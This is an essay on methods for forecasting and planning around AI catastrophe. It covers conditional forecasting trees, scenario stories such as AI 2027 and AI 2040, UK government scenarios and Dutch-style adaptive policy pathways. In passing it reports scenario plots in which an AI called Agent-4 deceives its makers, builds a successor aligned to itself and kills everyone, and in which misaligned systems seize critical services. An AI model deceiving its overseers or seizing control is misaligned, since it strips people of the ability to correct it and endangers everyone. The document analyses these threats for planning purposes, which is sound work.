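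McCaslin and colleagues report a question's score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the score of a question whose answer would settle U. That maximum is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is P(U).

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would prevent many people from voting, using their money or moving around freely. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if this happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The formula gives about 0.0020, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.0079. An unlikely event can therefore score highly if it would change a forecaster's estimate enough.

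The table shows the factor by which each group would multiply its estimate of extinction risk if a given event happened. The initial estimates averaged 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from voting, money or free movement, by 2030 | × 13.4 | × 1.9 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that has sought power, by 2050 | × 2.4 | × 1.4 |
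| A panel of experts judges that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and feasible, by 2030 | × 1.9 | × 0.8 |
| Spending on AI is high and attention to safety is low, by 2070 | × 1.3 | × 4.2 |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | × 0.8 | × 1.5 |

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among later questions, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 questions they compared scored higher than all ten popular ones.

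This is good evidence that popular questions are a poor guide to extinction risk, but weaker evidence that interviews are the best way to find better ones. The eight people who rated the final questions had also helped to select them, while the popular questions were chosen because they attracted users. The scores also depend on very few answers. The 25% in the example above accounts for most of the average score of the top-rated question for 2030, and no differences between individual questions were significant. A question included at random from the lower half of the first round came second among the experts' 2030 questions, which casts doubt on the first-round filter.

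The row about aligned AGI can also mislead. Superforecasters would lower their estimate if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, probably because that would suggest there was no AGI at all. That doesn't mean stopping alignment research would make people safer. McCaslin and colleagues allowed any relationship between the events, causal or not, so their trees can help identify events to watch, but changing those events wouldn't necessarily change the outcome. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a question matters for a decision. In the pause example, the 60% reliable verdict had a positive VOI by their measure, but the government should have ignored it.

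For the full tree, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events. One event was a judgment that extinction-level pathogens were feasible, and another was an AI accident that killed more than a million people and met an ineffective response. The group put the chance of both happening at 2.8%, and in that case its estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.94% to 6.2%. The risk would be 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and 0.3 times that level if none did.

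In August 2024, the institute followed the study with Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site where anyone can predict the risk of extinction, the chance of four of the most informative events, and the risk of extinction given each event. The study's earliest questions fall due in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

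### Missing branches and crowded ones

Barrett and Baum try to allow for the unknown by adding an "other" branch at many of their forks. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people make proper use of such a branch in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a tree of reasons why a car won't start, with six named causes and a branch for all other problems, and asked how often each would be responsible. On average, people attributed about 8% of failures to the last branch.

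A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. That 39% now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but the second group gave it 14%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, gave it 23% when about 61% belonged there. People had mostly spread the missing probability over the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

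Some of this may have been reasonable, since people who are shown a tree might assume that whoever drew it included the main causes. But the makers of a tree about superintelligence can't promise that, and their readers lack the experience of a mechanic, who has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start. Omissions are also more serious. In the car study, the percentages had to add up to 100 because the car had already failed, so a missing cause made the others look too likely. In a fault tree for a catastrophe that may never happen, a missing cause makes the catastrophe look less likely than it is.

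Adding branches can create the opposite error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the conditional trees study, asked specialists and non-specialists to judge possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede, and to imagine in increasing detail how each could come about. The more detail they imagined, the more likely each future seemed, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Tetlock calls people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who reason from one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the effect was stronger in them because they were more willing to entertain each story.

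An invented example shows why this is hard to correct for. Someone gives Canada an 80% chance of staying united and a 20% chance of breaking up. After imagining four ways it could break up, they give each one 10%, which brings the total to 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 33%, up from 20%, although the person has learned nothing about Canada.

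Something similar may have happened in the conditional trees study. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023 and 0.94% when they worked through the 16 combinations the following year. Two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that the cause could be either events in the meantime or the exercise itself. They required the probabilities of the 16 combinations to sum to 100%, which prevents the error in the Canadian example but does not stop people from overestimating the risk of extinction within each combination.

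### Dividing a path into steps

Dividing an outcome into alternative routes tends to raise its estimated probability, and dividing one route into steps tends to lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, calls underestimates of the second kind the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Giving each stage a 50% chance put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but he won the nomination.

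One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecast of 2% was wrong, but the reasoning was flawed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and gets through each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is weak and gets through each 40% of the time. Before the race, his chance at any one stage is 50%. His chance of getting through all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, seven times as high as 0.5⁶. If he survives five stages, he is very likely strong, and his chance at the sixth is 87%. Using 50% for every stage ignores the evidence from earlier successes that he is strong.

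Carlsmith acknowledges three ways his own chain could go wrong like this. People may not update fully on the earlier premises. They may be reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each additional premise lowers the total. And the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, so the product is only a lower bound. Small amounts of caution compound quickly. If each of six steps really had a 90% chance, the total would be 53%, but someone who lowered each to 80% would get 26%.

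He replies that a short argument can hide its conditions instead of removing them, and that some events do need many things to happen. A flaw in multiplying many estimates doesn't show that guessing the answer directly is better. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises: 65% that the systems become possible, 35% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 20% that deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He also wrote versions about avoiding catastrophe, which came to about 95%.

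This is a limited test, as Carlsmith admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The three-premise version requires less than the six-premise one, so its probability should be at least as high, but he puts it at 4.6%, against 5.1% for the longer one. The gap is trivial compared with his range of 1% to 40%, but it suggests that he was adjusting the individual probabilities towards a total he already had in mind.

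Others think the report breaks the wrong outcome into steps. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reviewed the report and put the risk above 77%. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Someone who shares that view would write a chain of conditions for survival, and the same reluctance to give high probabilities would then make survival look too unlikely. The choice of which outcome to break into steps therefore influences the answer.

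A tree can still show where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's decomposition of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes how Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters do this for Carlsmith's premises. Soares's figures fit the three-premise version closely: about 85% that the systems become possible, 95% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 95% that catastrophe then follows.

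Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their disagreement over whether the systems will be possible by 2070 accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and their disagreement over how hard it is to make them safe accounts for 2.7. The largest factor, almost five, comes from what they expect to happen once dangerous systems are in use. Carlsmith thinks people would often contain the damage, while Soares expects them to respond badly even to clear warnings. Evidence about how governments and companies react to serious AI accidents would therefore do more to settle their dispute than another forecast of when the systems will arrive.

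## Stories written forward year by year

A tree can cover many paths only by describing each one in a few words. A writer can instead follow a single path and work out what happens each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, tried this in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 assuming that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted the story to be as realistic as he could manage, meaning he knew of no other that was as detailed and clearly more plausible.

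He argued that most authors write backwards. They know how the story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas real events have no ending to aim for. Someone who has decided that AI will kill everyone will look for steps that lead to extinction, and will probably find some. Writing forwards doesn't remove this bias, since an author can have an ending in mind while writing the first year, but the author has to defend each year as likely to follow from the one before.

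The chance of the whole story is P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022 and 2023), and so on. Choosing the most likely sequel every year doesn't guarantee the most likely story. Suppose AI companies have a 60% chance of keeping their research secret next year and a 40% chance of publishing it (the numbers are invented). If they keep it secret, the most likely of many possible sequels has a 40% chance. If they publish, one sequel has a 90% chance. A writer working forward chooses secrecy and then its most likely sequel, a story with a 24% chance, but publication followed by its most likely sequel has a 36% chance. The writer can discover this only by going back and trying the other opening.

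### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues used the same method for *AI 2027*. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the story and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays an assigned role, and on comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 says its writers weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They first finished the race ending, in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, "starting from roughly the same premises". They therefore chose the kind of outcome they wanted before writing the second ending, which is close to the backward method that Kokotajlo had criticized. Because the premises are only roughly the same, the two versions may differ in more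 than the committee's vote, in which case the vote doesn't explain the whole difference between extinction and survival.

The vote is hard because OpenBrain has a rival. As the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes it, Agent-4 is making OpenBrain's research 50 times faster, the company is unsure whether Agent-4 is aligned, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. Continuing to use Agent-4 risks losing control to a misaligned AI, while shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give DeepCent the lead.

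The AI Futures Project wants neither ending. Its *AI 2040* says the race to superintelligence leads to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that even the slowdown was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. By the time the committee votes, it is too late to make the choices that might have led somewhere better, such as an agreement with China.

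### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project has turned the method into a test for policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The group thinks many proposals for handling AGI fail this test.

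One of its examples is retraining workers. After earlier waves of automation, displaced workers found new kinds of jobs. In a story where AI does all office work, the writer has to decide where the retrained people go. Manual jobs might absorb some of them, but only until automated researchers solve robotics. The group also quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI, which leaves open what the United States would do after winning. If it won by a year, it could use that year to hack or bomb China's AI projects, to sell China access, or to enjoy fast growth until China catches up.

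Making AI companies liable for harm does a little better. In the world of *AI 2027*, a liability law might have prevented some risky product launches, but it would not help a committee caught between Agent-4 and DeepCent. The group acknowledges that liability could matter more in a story about criminals misusing AI, or as part of a larger package. It advises defenders of a modest policy to find a story in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how much they had to change their main forecast to reach it.

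The test changed the group's own plans. While drafting a story about how the US government should act, the group wanted the United States and China to pause development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then noticed that each government would need a way to check that the other had really paused, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash program of verification research earlier in the story, and they now give such research a higher priority in real policy. A state-transition diagram would have shown the agreement as an arrow with a probability, and a planner could have tried to raise that probability without noticing that some of the technology needed to do so takes time to invent.

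Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The group compares it to asking construction firms for blueprints. A firm should have to supply them, but doing so doesn't entitle it to the contract. The test also assumes that governments mostly follow their interests. A commenter objected that Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls seem to come from ego or whim. The group had already partly allowed for this in a note. It accepts that ignorance or poor coordination can stop actors from serving their own interests, but wants the writer to explain why that happens.

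They admit four drawbacks. Degrees of confidence are hard to express in a story, because sentences like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" are awkward. Readers therefore can't tell which details the author would bet on, or which ones the argument depends on. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They worry most about anchoring, or staying too close to a single path. An author's best guess about the future may still be unlikely, and a policy that works in that future may fail in most others.

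Their remedies are footnotes, outside reviewers, and more stories with different starting conditions and branch points. To reduce anchoring, Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners use forecasts as material for building scenarios, and choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. Defense planners already do this for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely one is. A government could then learn from *AI 2027* without believing it was the most likely future, as long as it was one the government would handle badly.

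### A recommendation with predicted effects

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the story that had needed verification research. According to its announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it until 2040. The project recommends that governments carry out the plan but does not expect them to, so the later years of the story are predictions of what would happen if they did.

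In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers produced with the help of AI, describes the first year. The owners of large data centers and chip factories declare their purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and both countries pause all new training of AI models. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research resumes in 2030 and pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. People and AIs spend the next five years learning how to align smarter AI.

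Rodriguez and Cox (2026) list the plan's four principles in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Governments should slow AI progress to buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. The fourth principle is an example of year-by-year reasoning, because it responds to a danger that the first three would create. Computing power would keep growing while the agreement lasted. If the agreement then collapsed, companies that had been on the verge of automating AI research could return to the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and the race would go much faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

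The plan is meant to ensure that a country loses its new data centers if the deal breaks down. In Hamamoto's account, China builds its new centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that neither can protect them from the other. In a simple Markov chain, a relapse returns the world to the same race it left. Without this arrangement, the race would be worse the second time, so the plan is designed to bring it back to roughly what it had been.

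Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the story, explains its main rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. This exempts the most important actor from the group's own test. A commenter on the announcement asked why a US government worried about AI companies wouldn't simply take them over, since nationalization has precedents and election candidates compete to offer the simplest solution.

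One could reply that any recommendation has to assume that somebody follows it. This is a fair defense of the decision to negotiate in 2029, but *Plan A* also assumes that the American government keeps making good choices through at least two presidential elections. For this reason, one complaint that the blogger Zvi collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that the plan confuses realistic prediction with aspiration, is partly right. *Plan A* does separate the two in its introduction, but readers of the chapter on 2036 would have trouble telling them apart.

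### Four other plans

The document also describes four other ways the United States could respond to the same situation: sabotaging China's program (Plan B), using some of the American lead for safety work (Plan C), racing (Plan D), and stopping indefinitely (Plan S). It refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for Plan C and to the race ending for Plan D. Together, the two documents form a small tree of scenarios, with long stories for several branches.

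Hamamoto also reports odds from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the authors. The first column of figures gives the range across five authors. The other two give Lifland's median estimates, assuming the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
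|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's program | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: regulate at home | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: spend some of the lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland gives no separate figures for Plan S in this comparison. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect a complete halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race.

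Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. A government could still use his figures. If they are right, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.47 points. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" higher, at 5–20%, perhaps because more futures fit the looser description. They also report that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and that he compares the gamble to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

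The story does not show how much its six authors disagree. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at a third, and Ryan Greenblatt at 20%.

In the story, the deal with China comes before serious regulation in the United States. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow down too. Both versions could lead to the same world in 2040, so a list of final worlds would not show the difference between them.

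The PDF is 90 pages long, which has also put off readers. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* exists because its writer believed that many people who ought to read the original never would. The group had said in its announcement that summaries don't do such a story justice, but in September 2026 it added a one-page summary for policymakers.

### Five storylines with two endings each

The AI Futures Project wrote one story at a time and then looked for branches. *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with the range of futures instead. It places five scenarios along two axes, how fast AI progresses and how far a single actor dominates its development. Each scenario has a list of assumptions, a storyline in dated periods beginning in mid-2025, and two endings, for ten outcomes in total. In the introduction to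 the web version, *The future of AI*, the Centre invites policymakers to test their policies against a range of futures and find the ones that hold up.

In the scenario called "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, agents remain unreliable, and investors lose interest. Early in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run five times larger than any before it. In the first ending the bet fails, AI stocks crash, and society gradually gets used to cheap, useful and unspectacular tools. In the second the training run succeeds, and four months later another company, OmniAI, releases a comparable model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. A research group removes the safeguards in December, criminals use the model for a wave of automated hacking, and governments hurriedly ban open publication of large models.

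Unlike the fork in *AI 2027*, which depends on a vote, this one depends on whether a training run works, so a European minister can't choose between the endings at that point. In the second storyline, though, she would have about four months to respond between FrontierAI's breakthrough and OmniAI's release. Governments in the story spend that time treating the breakthrough as an isolated success. When OmniAI's model appears, they decline to restrict it because public services have come to rely on open models.

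The second ending also contradicts the scenario's own assumptions, which include a hard ceiling on AI capabilities and no reliable autonomous agents. The two endings therefore start from different facts about the technology, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any policy. Reading all five scenarios does protect against anchoring on one path. But they are not wholly independent of *AI 2027*, since the Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including that one. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had never spoken.

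### The record so far

Stories with dates can turn out to be wrong, and enough time has passed to check the first one. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had described excitement about chatbots building through 2023, training runs costing over $100 million, and American restrictions on selling chips to China, though the restrictions came in 2022, not 2024 as he predicted. He also foresaw that by 2025 making models bigger would matter less than letting them work longer before answering. For 2026 he predicted capable AI assistants and no effect on economic growth.

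He was wrong about several things. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives by 2026. He thought companies would build new chip factories faster than they did, and that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, when it got worse. He predicted that AI agents would learn their skills by playing games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them mostly on coding, mathematics and web research. But he got the broad sequence right, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

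This is a good record for a story written in 2021, though nobody scored it by a fixed standard. Collier chose which predictions to discuss, and Kokotajlo, who helped judge them, conceded that his claims about chip factories were too vague to grade. People are also more likely to revisit a forecast that seems to have come true, so the essay's success is weaker evidence about the method than a review of many such stories would be. Many of the best predictions extended existing trends, which is easier than foreseeing a break in one.

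The future described in *AI 2027* is harder to predict, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. The story looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological changes, including agents cooperating in very large groups, models that keep learning after training, entirely new designs, and an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI. When Collier asked how far the earlier success should raise her trust in the later story, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

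The *AI 2027* team assessed its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure it later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, according to Hamamoto, the team estimated that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. In the story, the committee votes in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the vote would come after 46 months, in early 2029. At 70 to 90%, it would come between January and November 2028.

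This arithmetic assumes that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful. Most of the story's speed comes from AI automating AI research, so a small error about when that starts or how much it helps could shift the vote by years. The grades also don't cover whether a company would catch a misaligned AI in time, how the committee would vote, or what would follow. Those steps separate extinction from survival, and they are still in the future.

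In the "Plateau" storyline, progress has slowed further by late 2026 and companies have turned to selling smaller models. The AI Futures Project's August estimate, if even roughly right, fits the faster stories much better, so a policymaker can now give "Plateau" less weight. Özcan and colleagues offered it as one of five possibilities, not as their forecast.

### Convincing steps and unlikely wholes

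Kokotajlo agrees with his critics that a fully worked-out story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that each added layer of speculation lowers its probability. Readers, however, may feel that added detail makes a story more likely.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on this in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

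They also tested professionals, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second (these are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers). The second group's average was over three times as high even though its event was more demanding, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

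Scenario writers do something very similar. The claim "AI will kill everyone by 2030" gives the reader no reason to believe it. A story can supply a cause for each step, as when Agent-4 deceives its makers and builds a successor aligned to itself, long before any AI releases a bioweapon. But the story must be less likely than the claim, because it is only one of many ways the claim could come true.

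The analysts can be partly excused, because no individual saw both questions and so none of them contradicted themselves. Being reminded of a possible cause can also be a good reason to raise an estimate. Someone who had never thought about how an AI company might lose control of its model could reasonably become more worried after reading *AI 2027*, but would be wrong to think that particular story more likely than loss of control in general. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for numbers of people out of 100 instead of percentages, the share of respondents who made this kind of error fell from about two-thirds to about a quarter. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly ask in how many of 100 futures a company faces the committee's dilemma, and in how many of those everything else happens as written.

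Any detailed history is improbable, including the one that will happen, so a story's low probability is not a serious objection by itself. Planners care more about features that many stories share. If a company had to choose between a suspect model and a close rival in 200 different stories, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of a company facing that choice would be 20%. A story's value therefore depends on how common its central problem is. To find that out, planners would need many stories or a tree, and they would still have to guard against errors from leaving out branches or splitting them too finely.

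The authors admit that writing a story might lead its author to overestimate its chances, because people tend to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine (the simulation heuristic). Readers may be affected as well. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* supported an argument with a fictional timetable, pointing out that Agent-4 had solved the problem of aligning its successor to itself in two months.

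Kokotajlo replies that concreteness can also lower belief. An author who tries to write out a possibility may find plot holes they can't fix, and conclude that it is less plausible than it seemed. The missing verification technology is a real example. But this reply applies much more to writers than to readers, who see the story only after its authors have repaired the holes they found. Readers can still resist, as Collier did when she found parts of the second half of *AI 2027* implausible, but she reads such material for a living and may not be typical.

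Critics have also disputed some of the predictions. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes the 50% economic growth in a single year that *AI 2040* depicts, Hamamoto reports. Kokotajlo had argued to Collier that growth rates used to be far lower than they are now and could rise again, and that grass and rabbits show how fast complex things can multiply. This is a good argument that such growth is possible, but a much weaker one that it would come as early as 2032. The authors say they are uncertain about their economic figures and confident only in the broad picture.

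The dispute over the timing of *AI 2027* is more technical. The scenario relied partly on a forecast that extrapolated the length of the tasks AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so the predicted length becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever the starting length. A physicist who blogs as titotal objected in 2025 that there was little evidence for a curve of this shape, and that the early date was largely a result of the shape itself.

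Kokotajlo and his co-authors replied that 2027 was their mode, the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and not their median, the year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving. When they finished writing, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-authors' ranged from 2031 to 2035. They had considered setting the story about a year later, but decided this would take a lot of work and hardly change its implications. They would have rewritten it if the model had led them to think 2027 was implausible. Their reply answers the charge that they were certain of the date, but it doesn't show that the curve was right. Putting a year in the title was also bound to make the story sound more definite than they were.

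They are probably right that the committee's dilemma would look much the same in 2029 as in 2027. The date matters more to a government trying to prepare. Alexander estimates that the devices needed to verify an agreement would take a year or two to get ready, so a government that expected the crisis in 2029 and met it in early 2028 might have only promises to offer China. If it tied its preparations to observable events instead of a calendar, it would depend less on the predicted year being right.

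## Plans that change when a threshold is crossed

A trigger is an observation that planners agree in advance will call for a change of plan. For example, a government could decide to tighten its chip controls once a rival's best models come within six months of its own companies' models.

Triggers are part of plans with several stages. Governments often use scenarios in a simpler way, asking how well one policy would work in each of several futures.

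### One policy, five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of futures written for this kind of test. For the first edition, in 2023, the Office worked with more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The new edition has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and can access it, whether it stays secure and under control, how widely people use it, how it affects jobs, and how far countries cooperate.

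| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of thinking tasks | Limited use, few job losses, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Downloadable models spread, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most thinking tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
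| Transformation Economy | The same | Heavy job losses, with profits going largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all thinking tasks | Companies neglect safety, and misaligned systems gain control of critical services |

None of the five futures includes a response by the UK government. This is deliberate, because officials could not test a licensing law against a story that already contained one. Suppose they want to require government testing before any company releases a powerful model in Britain. In Augmented Growth, shared international standards would already achieve much of what the law is for. In Open Frontier, criminals could download models from developers who ignored the law. In Take-Off, the United States controls the leading systems, so the law would need American cooperation. Officials could adjust the law until it worked tolerably well in all five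 futures, or conclude that no single version would.

Leaving out policy hardly matters for the question of how fast American and Chinese companies will improve their models, because Britain has little influence over that. It matters more for jobs, since a government that saw unemployment climb for two years would surely respond before 2030.

The tests also treat each future separately, although the Government Office for Science expects that the real future could move from one scenario into others. In its outlook for Slow Burn after 2030, for example, a slowdown makes it more likely that a sudden breakthrough will later surprise institutions. A policy suited to slow progress would then need replacing, but five separate tests do not show when to replace it or whether that would still be possible.

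The Office lists early warning as one use of its scenarios, but some events are better warnings than others. AI markets suffer a correction in 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, so officials could not tell from a crash which of the two they were heading for. They would learn more by checking whether cyber defenders were keeping up with attackers, which they generally do in Slow Burn but not in Open Frontier.

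### When each policy stops working

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning a sequence of policies. Haasnoot and colleagues developed it for Dutch water management, where planners had to allow for a sea level 35 to 85 cm higher by 2100 and a population of 12 to 24 million.

Planners first set a numerical target, such as how often they would accept a water shortage. They use scenarios that run year by year to check whether current policy would meet the target, and they list actions that could close any gap. For each action, they work out the tipping point, the conditions under which it would no longer meet the target. The action's sell-by date is when those conditions arrive, which differs between scenarios. A rough range is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

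Planners next join the actions into pathways, in which another action takes over when one reaches its sell-by date. They draw the possible sequences on a chart that looks like a metro map. Each action is a line, its tipping point is the terminus, and the transfer stations are the places where planners can still switch to another line. They drop the sequences that make no sense and choose a few preferred ones. Then they pick signposts, which are the things to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which planners should switch. The finished plan lists the actions to take now, the preparations needed now to keep later switches possible, and the actions that can wait.

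Haasnoot and colleagues illustrate the map with four actions. The current policy starts missing its target after four years. Actions A and D would then meet the target for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years. Action C would last as long as A and D except in Scenario X, where planners would have to switch to another action.

C may be the best policy to start with even though it doesn't work in every future. Suppose C costs 20, A costs 100, and scenario X has a 25% chance (these numbers are invented). Starting with C and switching to A if X happens costs 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 45 on average, compared with 100 for starting with A. Starting with C costs less on average as long as the chance of X is below 80%. This assumes that planners notice X in time and can still switch to A.

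They applied the same reasoning to their plan for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. They estimated that current policy would be enough for about 30 years, and that small improvements would add about ten. Raising the lake by 10 cm in spring would work until 2050–2060, by 60 cm until 2070–2090, and by 1.1 m beyond 2100. Starting with the largest rise would be illogical, because the country might never need it and could still do it later, as long as planning rules prevent construction that a higher lake would flood. If the government prevented floods by installing huge pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it would rule out the higher levels.

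Sell-by dates also depend heavily on the target. Haasnoot and colleagues had aimed to limit shortages to once in ten years, but later model runs suggested that their pathways matched a stricter target of once in 100 years. Under the original target, current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. They add that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when an action has stopped working. The problem is worse for AI, since a government that wants AI to be "safe" can't set a sell-by date for any of its policies until it decides how much risk it would accept.

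The Dutch plan relied on expert judgement and earlier studies because no suitable model of the delta existed, and Haasnoot and colleagues call it a first, tentative test. The test shows that planners can carry out the steps. It is much harder to establish whether they make better decisions as a result, because nobody can observe the same country under both kinds of plan.

### Thresholds on the Thames

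London has used an adaptive plan for its flood defences since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes to hold back storm tides and unusually high tides. Walls and embankments protect the areas downstream. The table combines the thresholds in Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) with the current deadlines in the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. "Storm level" means the water level that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, measured from the British reference point for heights.

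| Threshold | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Storm level at Southend, near the sea, exceeds 5.24 m | Raise the walls downstream of the barrier by 0.3–0.6 m | 2040 |
| The barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the walls upstream by 0.5 m | 2050 |
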